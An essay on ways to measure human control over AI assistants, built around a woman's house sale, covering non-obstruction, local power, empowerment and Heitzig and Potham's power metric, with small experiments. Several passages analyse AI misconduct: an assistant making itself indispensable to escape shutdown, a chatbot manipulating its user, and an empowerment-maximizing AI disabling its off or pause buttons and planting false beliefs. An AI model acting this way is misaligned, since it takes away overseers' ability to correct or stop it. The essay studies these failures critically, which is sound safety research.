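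Sen gives the example of an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors think the treatment would improve the chance of recovery, but they withhold it because the patient would have wanted them to. Sen thinks this serves the patient's liberty, although the patient does nothing. He concludes that looking only at who exercises control is "inadequate".

I find the example convincing, but it offers little support for the mind reader. The patient can't speak, so following their wishes is the closest the doctors can get to obeying them, whereas Dana's assistant ignores what she says. If doctors ignored what a conscious patient said, on the grounds that they knew what the patient really wanted, few people would say they were respecting the patient's liberty.

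The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen's way of describing freedom was too "athletic", as if a life went well only when people actively chose most of what was in it. Pettit answers that control can be indirect. People can be free in many matters that others look after for them, as long as their own preferences decide how those matters are handled.

Pettit holds that a person has control only if they get what they prefer *because* they prefer it, and he adds two conditions. The first, which Sen also accepts, is that control must hold whatever the person prefers. Suppose a prisoner comes to like prison and wants to stay. If staying counted as freedom because it matched his preference, anyone could become free by learning to want what they were going to get anyway. The same condition explains why Dana has no control over the sale in the backup and switch cases. She wants to sell and the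 house sells, but it would have sold even if she had wanted to keep it.

Pettit himself adds the other condition, that control must not depend on somebody else's goodwill. His argument has the same form as the one about the prisoner. If goodwill were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering whoever had power over them, or by learning not to mind having to flatter them.

In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash describes Pettit's favourite example, Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she likes. He bans macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Pettit denies that she is free, because her husband could start interfering whenever he wanted.

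Qizilbash describes Sen's reply, which compares three versions of a disabled person's life. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave the house. In the second, volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. In Pettit's view, she is free to go out only when she has servants. Sen thinks she is also free when she has volunteers, and that a theory should be able to distinguish that life from being stuck indoors. Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach can also distinguish having volunteers from having servants, for example if depending on volunteers damages her self-respect.

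Choice dependence fits Sen's view here better than Pettit's. Suppose a company lends Dana an assistant that follows 99.9% of her orders, but the company can change this whenever it likes. Another assistant comes with a contract she can enforce, but it follows only 99% of her orders because it sometimes breaks down. Choice dependence is higher with the company's assistant. Pettit would prefer the one with the contract, and a more accurate estimate of the 99.9% wouldn't change his mind, because he objects to the company's power to change how often the assistant follows Dana's orders.

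His condition also clarifies what is wrong in the mind reader case. The assistant does what Dana wants "whatever she says", presumably even if she says "stop reading my mind". If she could dismiss it, we could trace each of its guesses back to her decision to keep it on. Pettit calls this virtual control. Other people run part of a person's life, and the person lets them only because the results are satisfactory, and would step in if they weren't. Pettit's later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the difference between active and virtual control as independent of the difference between direct and indirect control.

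Virtual control is a good description of a veto that works. A veto can give Dana control without her using it, but only if she would notice a bad sale and stop it. In the rubber-stamp case she never opens the notices, so she has a veto but not virtual control.

### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned the idea that control should hold whatever a person prefers into a formal test, which he called non-obstruction. Take a set of goals the person might have. For each goal, work out how well the person would do by pursuing it with the AI switched on, and how well with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive for that set if, for every goal P in it:

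value of P when the person pursues P with the AI on ≥ value of P when the person pursues P with the AI off

In Turner's toy game, a person who leaves the AI off can end up with either donuts or dogs. With the AI on, the AI picks the ending, and it can also pick pancakes. If it always picks pancakes, it obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs, and if it always picks dogs, it obstructs everyone who prefers donuts. Since no fixed ending suits everyone, an AI that doesn't know what the person wants can avoid obstructing people only by giving them some say in the ending.

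The test covers what would actually happen if the person had each goal, regardless of whether the AI means well or has any goals. The result also depends on the person's abilities, because each comparison uses the best plan that this person could come up with. A clever AI might severely obstruct an ordinary person but hardly affect someone who could outwit it.

Suppose that without the assistant, Dana could have kept her house or sold it through an estate agent. The assistant obstructs neither goal in the order case, but it obstructs the goal of keeping the house in the backup and switch cases. The mind reader obstructs neither goal, because if Dana wanted to keep her house, she would keep it.

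The result depends heavily on what would happen with the AI off. Turner points out that if some other AI were about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that killed them first would not count as obstructive. Similarly, if the bank were about to repossess Dana's house, an assistant that sold it against her wishes might pass the test. Some goals also have to be left out from the start, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, because every AI obstructs it.

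### Carey and Everitt's version

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) express non-obstruction in a structural causal influence model. This is a structural causal model in which some variables are decisions. Those variables have no equations until we choose a policy for the AI, which supplies them. In their model, the AI acts, a person tells it to carry on or shut down, and the AI then obeys or doesn't.

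Their definition uses a list of ways the person might have been different. Each item on the list changes the person's utility function and also how the person behaves as a result. For example, someone who dislikes a chatbot might have liked it, and would then not have asked it to shut down. The AI's policy is non-obstructive if, for every item on the list:

expected utility under the policy ≥ expected utility if the AI shuts down

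Carey and Everitt use their model to show the problem with a mind reader. Their chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, then does the opposite of what the user asks. The two reversals cancel out, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user had only wanted to be obeyed, the user's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot shut down, so the policy is obstructive. Dana's mind reader fails in the same way if we add the goal of being obeyed to the set. Whether a mind reader obstructs her therefore depends on whether we let her care about how decisions are made or only about what happens to the house.

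Their main theorem connects non-obstruction to obedience and vigilance. An AI is obedient if it always shuts down when told to, and a person is vigilant if they tell it to shut down whenever letting it continue would be worse for them. An AI is non-obstructive for every change to the person that leaves their vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and makes sure the person is vigilant.

The theorem's restriction to changes that preserve vigilance matters in the rubber-stamp case. If we treat Dana's veto as the instruction to shut down, the assistant is obedient because the veto works. If the sale happens to suit her, she also counts as vigilant, because she had no need to veto it, even though she never opened the notice. The problem would show up if Dana wanted to keep the house and still didn't open the notice, but the theorem excludes that case because she would not be vigilant.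 An assistant could therefore pass until it made a decision that didn't suit Dana, and only then would we find out that she had no real control.

Carey and Everitt point out that comparing the outcome with what would happen if the AI were shut down also opens a loophole, because the AI may have made itself indispensable before anyone considers shutting it down. Suppose Dana's life without an assistant has a utility of 0. The assistant takes over her passwords and accounts, so that shutting it down would bring her to −50. It then sells her house against her wishes, which brings her to −20. She is still better off than if she shut it down, so the comparison favours the assistant. Carey and Everitt close the loophole with a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

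An assistant can't easily check any of this. Obedience requires only understanding what shutting down means, but vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, an AI that already had that function would need instructions much less.

### How much Dana can change the assistant

Turner also proposed a measure of how much a person can change an AI's policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation. It uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells us about another:

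the largest possible mutual information between the person's policy now and the AI's policy at a later time

We calculate this for a given starting situation and initial AI policy. "Largest possible" means the highest result across all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies the person can follow.

Suppose Dana can set her assistant to one of four policies: always sell, never sell, sell above a certain price, or ask her first. The score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the setting always works, and 0 if the assistant disables the settings page.

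Bits are a poor guide to whether Dana gets the policy she asked for. Suppose there are only two policies. If the assistant installs the wrong one 10% of the time, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If it installs the wrong one half the time, her setting has no effect and the score is 0. But if it *always* installs the wrong one, the score is 1 bit, because her setting fully determines the assistant's policy. Turner acknowledges this problem, and also that trivial changes count. If Dana could choose one of eight fonts for the assistant's letters as well as one of the four policies, her score would rise from 2 bits to 5.

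The measure also doesn't give credit for ordinary obedience. An assistant whose unchangeable policy is to do whatever Dana says scores 0, because nothing she does can alter that policy. Turner intends this, and gives the example of an AI that jumps left whenever the person does, which shouldn't count as letting itself be corrected. This makes sense for his purpose, but the assistant in the order case could have this same policy, and Dana would still be the author of the sale.

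### Harms's local power

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure called local power, which requires that a wish lead to an act and that the act lead to an outcome. Harms later withdrew the larger AI objective that included this measure, but the measure is useful on its own.

Harms first considered comparing what a person gets by acting with what they would get by doing nothing. This doesn't work if an AI can read the person's wishes from their body language. Suppose the AI gives Queen Alice whatever she most wants as soon as she does anything at all. She would appear very powerful, because acting is much better for her than doing nothing, but it makes no difference *which* action she takes.

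The solution is to separate what Alice does from what other people can read in her face. Imagine that her face shows the wishes of a stranger, picked at random. We then compare two situations:

- Alice orders according to her own values, while her face shows the stranger's.
- Alice orders according to the stranger's values, while her face shows the stranger's.

Her face is the same in both, so any difference must come from the order. Alice's local power is how much better the result is when she orders for herself, judged by her own values. In symbols, let v be Alice's values, v′ the stranger's, a an order based on v, and a′ an order based on v′. Then:

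local power = average of v(outcome of a, given v′) − average of v(outcome of a′, given v′)

In Harms's example, Alice gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The stranger gives each food a random whole number on the same scale, so each is equally likely to be the stranger's favourite.

Suppose first that her servants are careless. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Alice gets pizza if she orders it and they bring it, or if she orders something else and they bring pizza by mistake:

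0.9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645

She gets cake and broccoli 0.1775 of the time each. The average value of her dinner is therefore:

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

If she orders for the stranger instead, each food arrives a third of the time. The average value to Alice is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3, so her local power is about 31. The table gives the results for two other sets of servants.

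| Servants | Alice orders for herself | Alice orders for the stranger | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row bring whatever her face shows, which in this calculation is the stranger's favourite. Her order has no effect, so she has no power over dinner. In reality her face would show her own wishes, and she would have pizza every night.

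Those dinners would be slightly better than the ones from obedient servants. Alice orders the wrong thing 10% of the time, so the obedient servants give her dinners worth 70 on average, while the mind readers give her 80. If we add λ times her local power to the value of her dinner, the obedient servants score 70 + 56.7λ and the mind readers still score 80. The obedient servants score higher when λ is above about 0.18. This threshold would be higher if Alice made more mistakes.

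Local power also drops to 0 if something stops Alice's values from affecting her orders. Harms considers an AI that makes the person order pizza, no matter what they like, because pizza is easiest for it to provide. The order still completely determines the dinner, but Alice and the stranger give the same order, so the two averages are equal.

### Why the stranger's values must be fixed in advance

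If the stranger's values were picked from those that Alice herself was likely to have, an AI that can influence her could raise her score by changing which values she was likely to have.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice has the values given above and a 20% chance that her values are random, and we pick the stranger's values in the same way. If the servants are obedient, ordering for the stranger gives Alice an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 13.3 = 58.7, so her local power is 70 − 58.7 = 11.3. If an AI made her tastes completely unpredictable, the average would fall to 13.3 and her local power would rise to 56.7, five times as high, even though she would control nothing more than before.

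If Alice always had the same values, the stranger would always share them and her local power would be 0. So when someone's local power is negative because their orders tend to backfire, an AI could instead improve the score by making their values more predictable.

Harms avoids this by fixing the probabilities of the stranger's values in advance, so that nothing the AI does can change them. Harms gives simple values higher probabilities than complicated ones, and admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. But it usually isn't possible to treat all values as equally likely, because there are infinitely many.

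Even when the probabilities are fixed, the choice of probabilities affects the measured power. If we always picked a stranger whose favourite was broccoli, ordering for the stranger would give Alice an average of −40.5, and her local power with obedient servants would be 110.5 instead of 56.7, even though the servants would be no more obedient. An AI could also still change what Alice wants under a fixed distribution, which needs a separate test.

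### The measures on Dana's sale

We apply local power to the seven cases by assuming that Dana says what she wants, except in the rubber-stamp case, where she never responds. Getting it is worth 1 to her and not getting it is worth 0. The stranger is equally likely to want to sell or keep the house. When the assistant obeys Dana completely, her local power is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, her maximum score. In the obstruction column, the only goals are selling and keeping.

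| Case | Action dependence | Value dependence | Does the assistant obstruct a goal? | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | Yes, keeping | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | Yes, keeping | 0 |
| Mind reader | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Menu | 1 | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 1 for her new wish, 0 for her old one | Yes, keeping | 0.5 |
| Rubber stamp | 1 | 0 | Yes, if she would still ignore the notice | 0 |

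In the switch case, Dana's action dependence is 0 for whether the house sells but 1 for who buys it. If we average over many decisions, an assistant could exploit this. If it decides to sell the house and lets her settle 19 details, such as the buyer and the moving date, her average is 19/20, or 0.95.

Local power handles this better because it accounts for how much each decision matters to Dana. Suppose the choice between keeping and selling the house makes a difference of 100 to her, and the choice between the two buyers makes a difference of 2. Deciding whether to sell would give her a local power of 50, and picking the buyer would give her 1. She would need to decide 50 details of that size to make up for losing the decision about the house.

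In the rubber-stamp case, Dana's action dependence is at its maximum because a veto would have stopped the sale. That calculation sets her veto to 1 regardless of whether she would ever have used it. Value dependence and local power both depend on how often she would. If she opened one notice in twenty and vetoed any sale in those notices that she didn't want, her value dependence would be 0.05 and her local power would be 0.025, also 5% of its maximum. A designer could estimate how often she would veto an unwanted sale by occasionally sending her a proposal she was sure to dislike and recording whether she objected.

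The menu case is harder. Dana's choice between the two offers completely determines who buys the house, and she can prevent the sale by refusing both. The assistant doesn't obstruct her either, since she can still go to an estate agent instead. Even if it pairs the offer it favours with one nobody would accept, her action dependence is 1, because the house would have gone to the other buyer if she had picked the other offer.

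Sen (1987) criticises economics for a similar oversight in *Freedom of Choice*. Standard theory values a set of options by the one the person picks, so taking away all the others makes the person no worse off. Sen distinguishes how much freedom someone has from how much that freedom is worth to them, and argues that removing options can reduce a person's freedom even if they would have made the same choice. By that standard, Dana may have lost some freedom when the assistant removed 98 of the offers, even if the best one was still on her list.

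Local power can measure this loss if we apply it to the choice among all the offers. Suppose Dana and the stranger each value every offer at a random number between 0 and 1, and Dana always picks the best offer she sees. On average, the better of two random offers is worth 2/3 to Dana and an offer picked for the stranger is worth 1/2 to her, so her average local power is about 0.17. If the assistant showed her all 100 offers, the best would be worth 100/101 on average, and her local power would be 0.49. If it showed her all 100 but she read only ten, her local power would be 0.41.

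But the assistant would still have decided which offers Dana saw, and the score doesn't reflect that. With these random values, each of the 4,950 possible pairs gives her the same score of 0.17, whether the assistant picked the pair at random or chose the two buyers it preferred. A more realistic distribution would give similar values to similar offers, so showing her two nearly identical ones would lower the score. The assistant could then raise her score by showing her the two most different offers from the buyers it preferred.

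## Measuring how much a person is able to bring about

Choice dependence covers one outcome at a time, such as the sale of Dana's house. We can also measure how much Dana is able to bring about overall, whether or not she ever does it. An assistant can calculate this while deciding how to act, before anything has happened, and nobody has to specify in advance which outcomes she will care about.

The drawback of this measure is that a person can score highly even when the AI does everything. Suppose the assistant chooses Dana's meals, investments and holidays for ten years, but would have obeyed her if she had ever objected. Dana would score highly because she could have brought about almost anything, even though she authored very little.

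### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, a channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest number of bits it can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat the world as a channel from an organism's actions to what it later senses. They had introduced the capacity of this channel in 2005 under the name "empowerment", and they describe it as the options available and visible to the organism. In symbols:

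empowerment = the largest possible I(A; S)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is what the person can observe later, and I is mutual information. As in Turner's measure of how much a person can change an AI, we take the maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities. The person doesn't have to act in the way that gives this maximum, or act at all, because the measure covers only potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*.

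If Dana has k possible actions and each is certain to lead to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ k bits. Choosing whether to sell her house gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and choosing among 1,024 paint colours for it gives her log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If an assistant built to maximize her empowerment could offer her only one of these choices, it would let her pick the colour and would decide for her whether to sell.

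### The problem of trivial options

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can score arbitrarily higher on empowerment by offering useless options than by offering useful ones.

In the paper's numerical example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one policy, the robot blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the board and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would choose the first policy, and the person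 would reach none of their goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. It is 0 bits for the switchboard and 2 bits for the useful robot, so it does separate the two policies. But it has the same fault as Turner's measure, because it stays the same if somebody rewires the robot's controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome. To avoid this fault, a measure has to include whether people attain their goals.

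The measures also disagree when there are no trivial options or crossed wires. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal, empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best in only 57.8% of environments.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on attaining goals, and they revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). In the revised version, a goal is any set of states of the world, such as all those in which Dana no longer owns her house. For each possible goal, we suppose that the person is pursuing it and calculate C, the probability that they attain it, with a discount for delay. C is 1 if the goal is already met. The person's power, in bits, is then:

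individual power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose Dana is certain to attain whichever of four goals she pursues. Leaving out discounting and goals already met, the sum is 4 × 1² = 4, and her power is 2 bits. If she has only an even chance of attaining the goal she pursues, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and her power is 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, her power in this second case would be 1 bit.

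The form of this equation comes from seven axioms. The first four require that:

- the labels of the goals make no difference;
- power rises continuously as any goal becomes easier to attain;
- when we compare two situations, goals that are equally attainable in both don't affect the result;
- adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

Together these axioms force power to be a function of a sum with one term for each goal. The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability: power rises if some probability is moved from a goal that is hard to attain to one that is easier. This makes each term grow faster than C does. The sixth is that making every goal less attainable by the same factor never changes which of two situations gives more power. Only terms of the form C^ζ (times a constant) satisfy this. The seventh is that power over unconnected parts of life adds up. If Dana can choose among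 4 houses and 8 holidays, she has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = 5 is the sum of log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3. This axiom requires the logarithm, which Heitzig and Potham had called "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025.

The axioms for C leave its exact formula open, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one. Their main argument for setting the exponent ζ to 2 is symmetry. A person who can choose among k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If pure chance selects the outcome instead, ζ = 2 gives exactly −log₂ k bits.

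Because the measure favors reliability, it can score an assistant that ignores Dana above one that usually does what she wants. Suppose her only goals are to sell the house this year and to still own it at the end of the year. An assistant that does what she wants 70% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, gives her log₂(0.49 + 0.49) = −0.03 bits. An assistant that sells the house whatever she says gives her log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits, which is a higher score even though she has no say. Channel capacity reverses the ranking, with 0.12 bits for the first assistant and 0 for the second.

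### From one person to everyone

For a population, Heitzig and Potham combine individual power as follows:

present power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. Present power is −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If we take away one person's only bit and give 100 bits to the other, present power falls slightly below 0, so no gain to the second person can make up for the loss. With ξ = 3, no gains to seven other people could make up for that loss.

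The formula also penalizes population growth. Each new person adds a positive amount to the sum, so present power falls even if everyone is as free as before. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics when an AI's decisions affect very large numbers of people.

The measure then combines present power over time and over possible futures in a similar way, so that the total is highest when power is steady and certain. The AI chooses actions with a higher total more often, but doesn't always choose the highest, in case the measure or the AI's model of the world is wrong. Altogether, designers must set six numbers that express value judgments, such as how much to discount the future and how strongly to protect the least powerful.

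### The behaviour Heitzig and Potham derive

Heitzig and Potham work out what an AI with this objective would do in several small models. In one that resembles the menu case, the AI limits the number of options because people are more likely to pick the wrong one when they see more. If Dana is about 20 times as likely to pick the offer she wants as any particular other offer, their formula gives a best menu of about 19 offers.

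| Offers shown | Chance she picks the one she wants | Channel capacity if she makes no mistakes | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

This is an improvement on showing her everything but, as with local power, the score is the same whichever 19 offers the assistant selects.

The AI also asks for confirmation, in case the person made a mistake. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a person's chance of getting what they want, after discounting, is 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.96 if the AI asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. So the AI asks once. It makes binding promises about how it will respond, because people who know what it will do can plan better.

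The AI's response to being switched off is less reassuring. It usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently remove the power people get from its help. It may also disable the pause button if people would press it often or depend heavily on the AI. An objective based on human power can therefore give an AI a reason to resist a human decision. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it.

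Their further predictions, such as that the AI would share resources fairly and follow social norms, are hypotheses they have not formally analyzed. They also think the AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped those people coordinate. The theory assumes a finite world in which no state recurs and a known set of possible goals. Above all, it assumes a model of how people act when they pursue each goal.

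We apply both measures to Dana's seven cases in this table to show how much depends on this model. The only outcomes and goals are selling and keeping the house, and there is no discounting.

| Case | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 0, or 1 if the two buyers count as different outcomes | 0, or 1 if the goals are the two buyers |
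| Mind reader | 0 for her words, 1 if her expression counts as an action | 0 for her words, 1 if her expression counts as an action |
| Menu | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 0 if the model includes the effect of the persuasion, otherwise 1 |
| Rubber stamp | 1 | 0 if the model has her ignoring the notice, 1 if it has her reading it |

Empowerment counts Dana's veto in full even though she never uses it. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this only if the assistant has an accurate model of her habits, and they warn that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong. If the assistant's model wrongly predicted that Dana reads her notices, the measure would give her as much power as in the order case.

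### Tests of assistants trained to empower people

Heitzig and Potham left empirical tests of their measure to later work, but other researchers have trained assistants to increase versions of empowerment. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe a hallway where heavy objects block a person's way. A robot could carry the person, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Du and colleagues wanted a robot that clears the path without having to guess where the person is going.

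The first test used a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it had a list of two possible goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal wasn't on its list, and to 50% when it considered every square. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal, and the person could only wait beside it. The robot that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other robot had the true goal on its list of two.

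Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. One version of the copilot received a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers approximated by how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% without the bonus. They also felt more in control, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing.

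A copilot that prevents landing has the same fault as an assistant that discourages Dana from selling because she would have fewer options afterwards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) gives the example of a family deciding to have a child. The child will limit where they can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't hinder them.

Myers and colleagues replaced the largest possible mutual information with the amount that results from how the person actually behaves, which is easier to estimate. They call this effective empowerment and prove that, over a long enough horizon, a higher value guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world, so it does not rule out high values that come from trivial options.

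They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The assistant played with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play, and no real people took part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant's lead over the random one was smaller, at 8.4 to 6.0.

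In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. They took finished programs, cut each one off at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch that was predictable enough and stop there. They reasoned that writing predictable text gives a person little influence over what follows, so the assistant should write it and leave the real decisions to the programmer.

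When a language model played the programmer, this raised the success rate by an average of 192% over assistants trained on ordinary completions. That model had also written the training programs, but the method still did better than the alternatives when a different model played the programmer. Eighteen people then tried, in random order, a small assistant trained this way and an untrained version that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which.

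| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked the trained assistant better, perhaps only because it interrupted them less and wrote less. The study didn't measure whether they made more of the important decisions. Predictability is also a doubtful sign that a decision is unimportant. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could predict when a person would take an action and take it for them. If everyone who knows Dana can tell that she'll accept a certain offer, such an agent might accept it for her, as in the mind reader case.

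### When helping one person weakens another

These experiments involved one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. On a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach goals while an assistant trained to help the user moved boxes. The researchers measured the bystander's influence over the next three steps and compared it with the influence the bystander would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

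They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

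Any decrease counts under their definition, so these rates don't show how much power bystanders lost. One assistant reduced a bystander's power by moving onto the bystander's goal and staying there. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The assistant trained to empower the user did less harm than the one that inferred the user's goal, especially when the assistants could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user. When the empowering assistant calculated the user's power, it assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

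One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly lowered the user's reward. It also gave the two people equal weight, which a user may not want from their own assistant. If Dana has a lodger, an assistant that counted their power equally might resist her decision to sell.

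### Which goals should count

The main objection to all these measures is that they count options or goals regardless of which ones matter. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the switchboard problem, because switches that serve no goal add nothing to the sum, but it still has the paint problem if each colour is a goal.

Suppose one assistant keeps Dana's house but lets her choose among 1,024 colours for it, while another lets her sell or keep it but always paints it white. If selling, keeping and each colour all count as goals, the first assistant lets her attain 1,025 goals (10 bits), including "keep", which is met whatever she does. The second lets her attain 3 (1.6 bits), including "white". The second assistant would score higher only if selling and keeping each counted for more than 1,023 colours combined.

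Heitzig and Potham recognize that the results will be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They propose an alternative in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list of goals. But someone still has to decide how finely to describe the world, and a description that distinguishes 1,024 colours has a separate goal for each one.

They reply that a ranking would bring back the problem they set out to avoid. People's goals change, their behaviour doesn't fully reveal those goals, and predictions about them are always uncertain. Du and colleagues' robot shows the danger, since it guessed wrong and blocked the person's way.

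This argument works well against guessing what Dana wants, but less well against considering how much a decision matters to her. An assistant can know that whether to sell the house matters more to her than what colour it is, without knowing whether she wants to sell. Counting every goal equally also makes a value judgment, because it implies that having a thousand colours to choose from matters more than being able to decide whether to sell.

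Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the AI weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it learns. But a person's most likely goals may not be her most important ones. If Dana thinks about decorating every month and about moving once in twenty years, choosing paint would get more weight than choosing a home. Local power weights decisions by how much is at stake for her, but the assistant then needs to know her values. She could instead tell the assistant which decisions she wants to make herself, but she would have to revise the list as her life changed, and she might leave out decisions she didn't foresee.

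## Tracking human agency over time and across groups

A measure of what Dana can bring about today can't show whether she could do more last year. She might lose a little power with each task she hands over, without any single loss looking serious. Researchers worried about this have tried to track human agency, roughly people's capacity to shape what happens to them. Some study groups and whole populations as well as individuals.

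### Adding up attainable goals

In the conference paper *Position* (2024), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that an AI can be truthful and do what people intend, yet still harm them by changing what they intend. If Dana comes to want whatever her assistant recommends, telling the assistant to follow her intentions no longer restrains it. The three think an AI may need a separate aim of preserving people's long-term agency.

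A 2023 proposal treats a person's agency as the summed value of the goals she can still attain. An update function gives each goal's new value after the AI acts, and a penalty applies when goals lose value. The AI's objective adds this agency term to a term for following the person's intent.

They want AI systems, rather than people, to do more and more of this forecasting, because they think people have no biological or psychological defences against losing agency. The worry is reasonable, but with this arrangement the assistant both estimates the value of Dana's goals and predicts its own effect on them.

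Mitelut and colleagues found that agency loss can occur even in simple simulated environments with agents that recommend actions and learn by temporal-difference learning. In this method, a system estimates how good each action is and adjusts the estimate towards the results it gets.

A small example shows one way this could happen. Suppose Dana has ten hobbies, each worth 1 to her, and the assistant starts with an estimate of 0 for all of them. Each week it recommends the hobby with the highest estimate, she follows the advice, and it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the value she got. In the first week it picks gardening at random, and the estimate for gardening rises to 0.1. The other nine are still at 0, so it recommends gardening every week from then on. If a neglected hobby loses 5% of its value each week as her skills fade, the other nine are worth about 0.07 each after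 a year. Her total has fallen from 10 to about 1.6, although the assistant never deceived her and she was satisfied every week.

A sum can also hide losses. Suppose Dana has three goals worth 5, 3 and 2, and an action by the assistant changes these values to 12, 1 and 0. The sum rises from 10 to 13, so by this measure her agency has grown, even though she has lost one goal completely and most of another.

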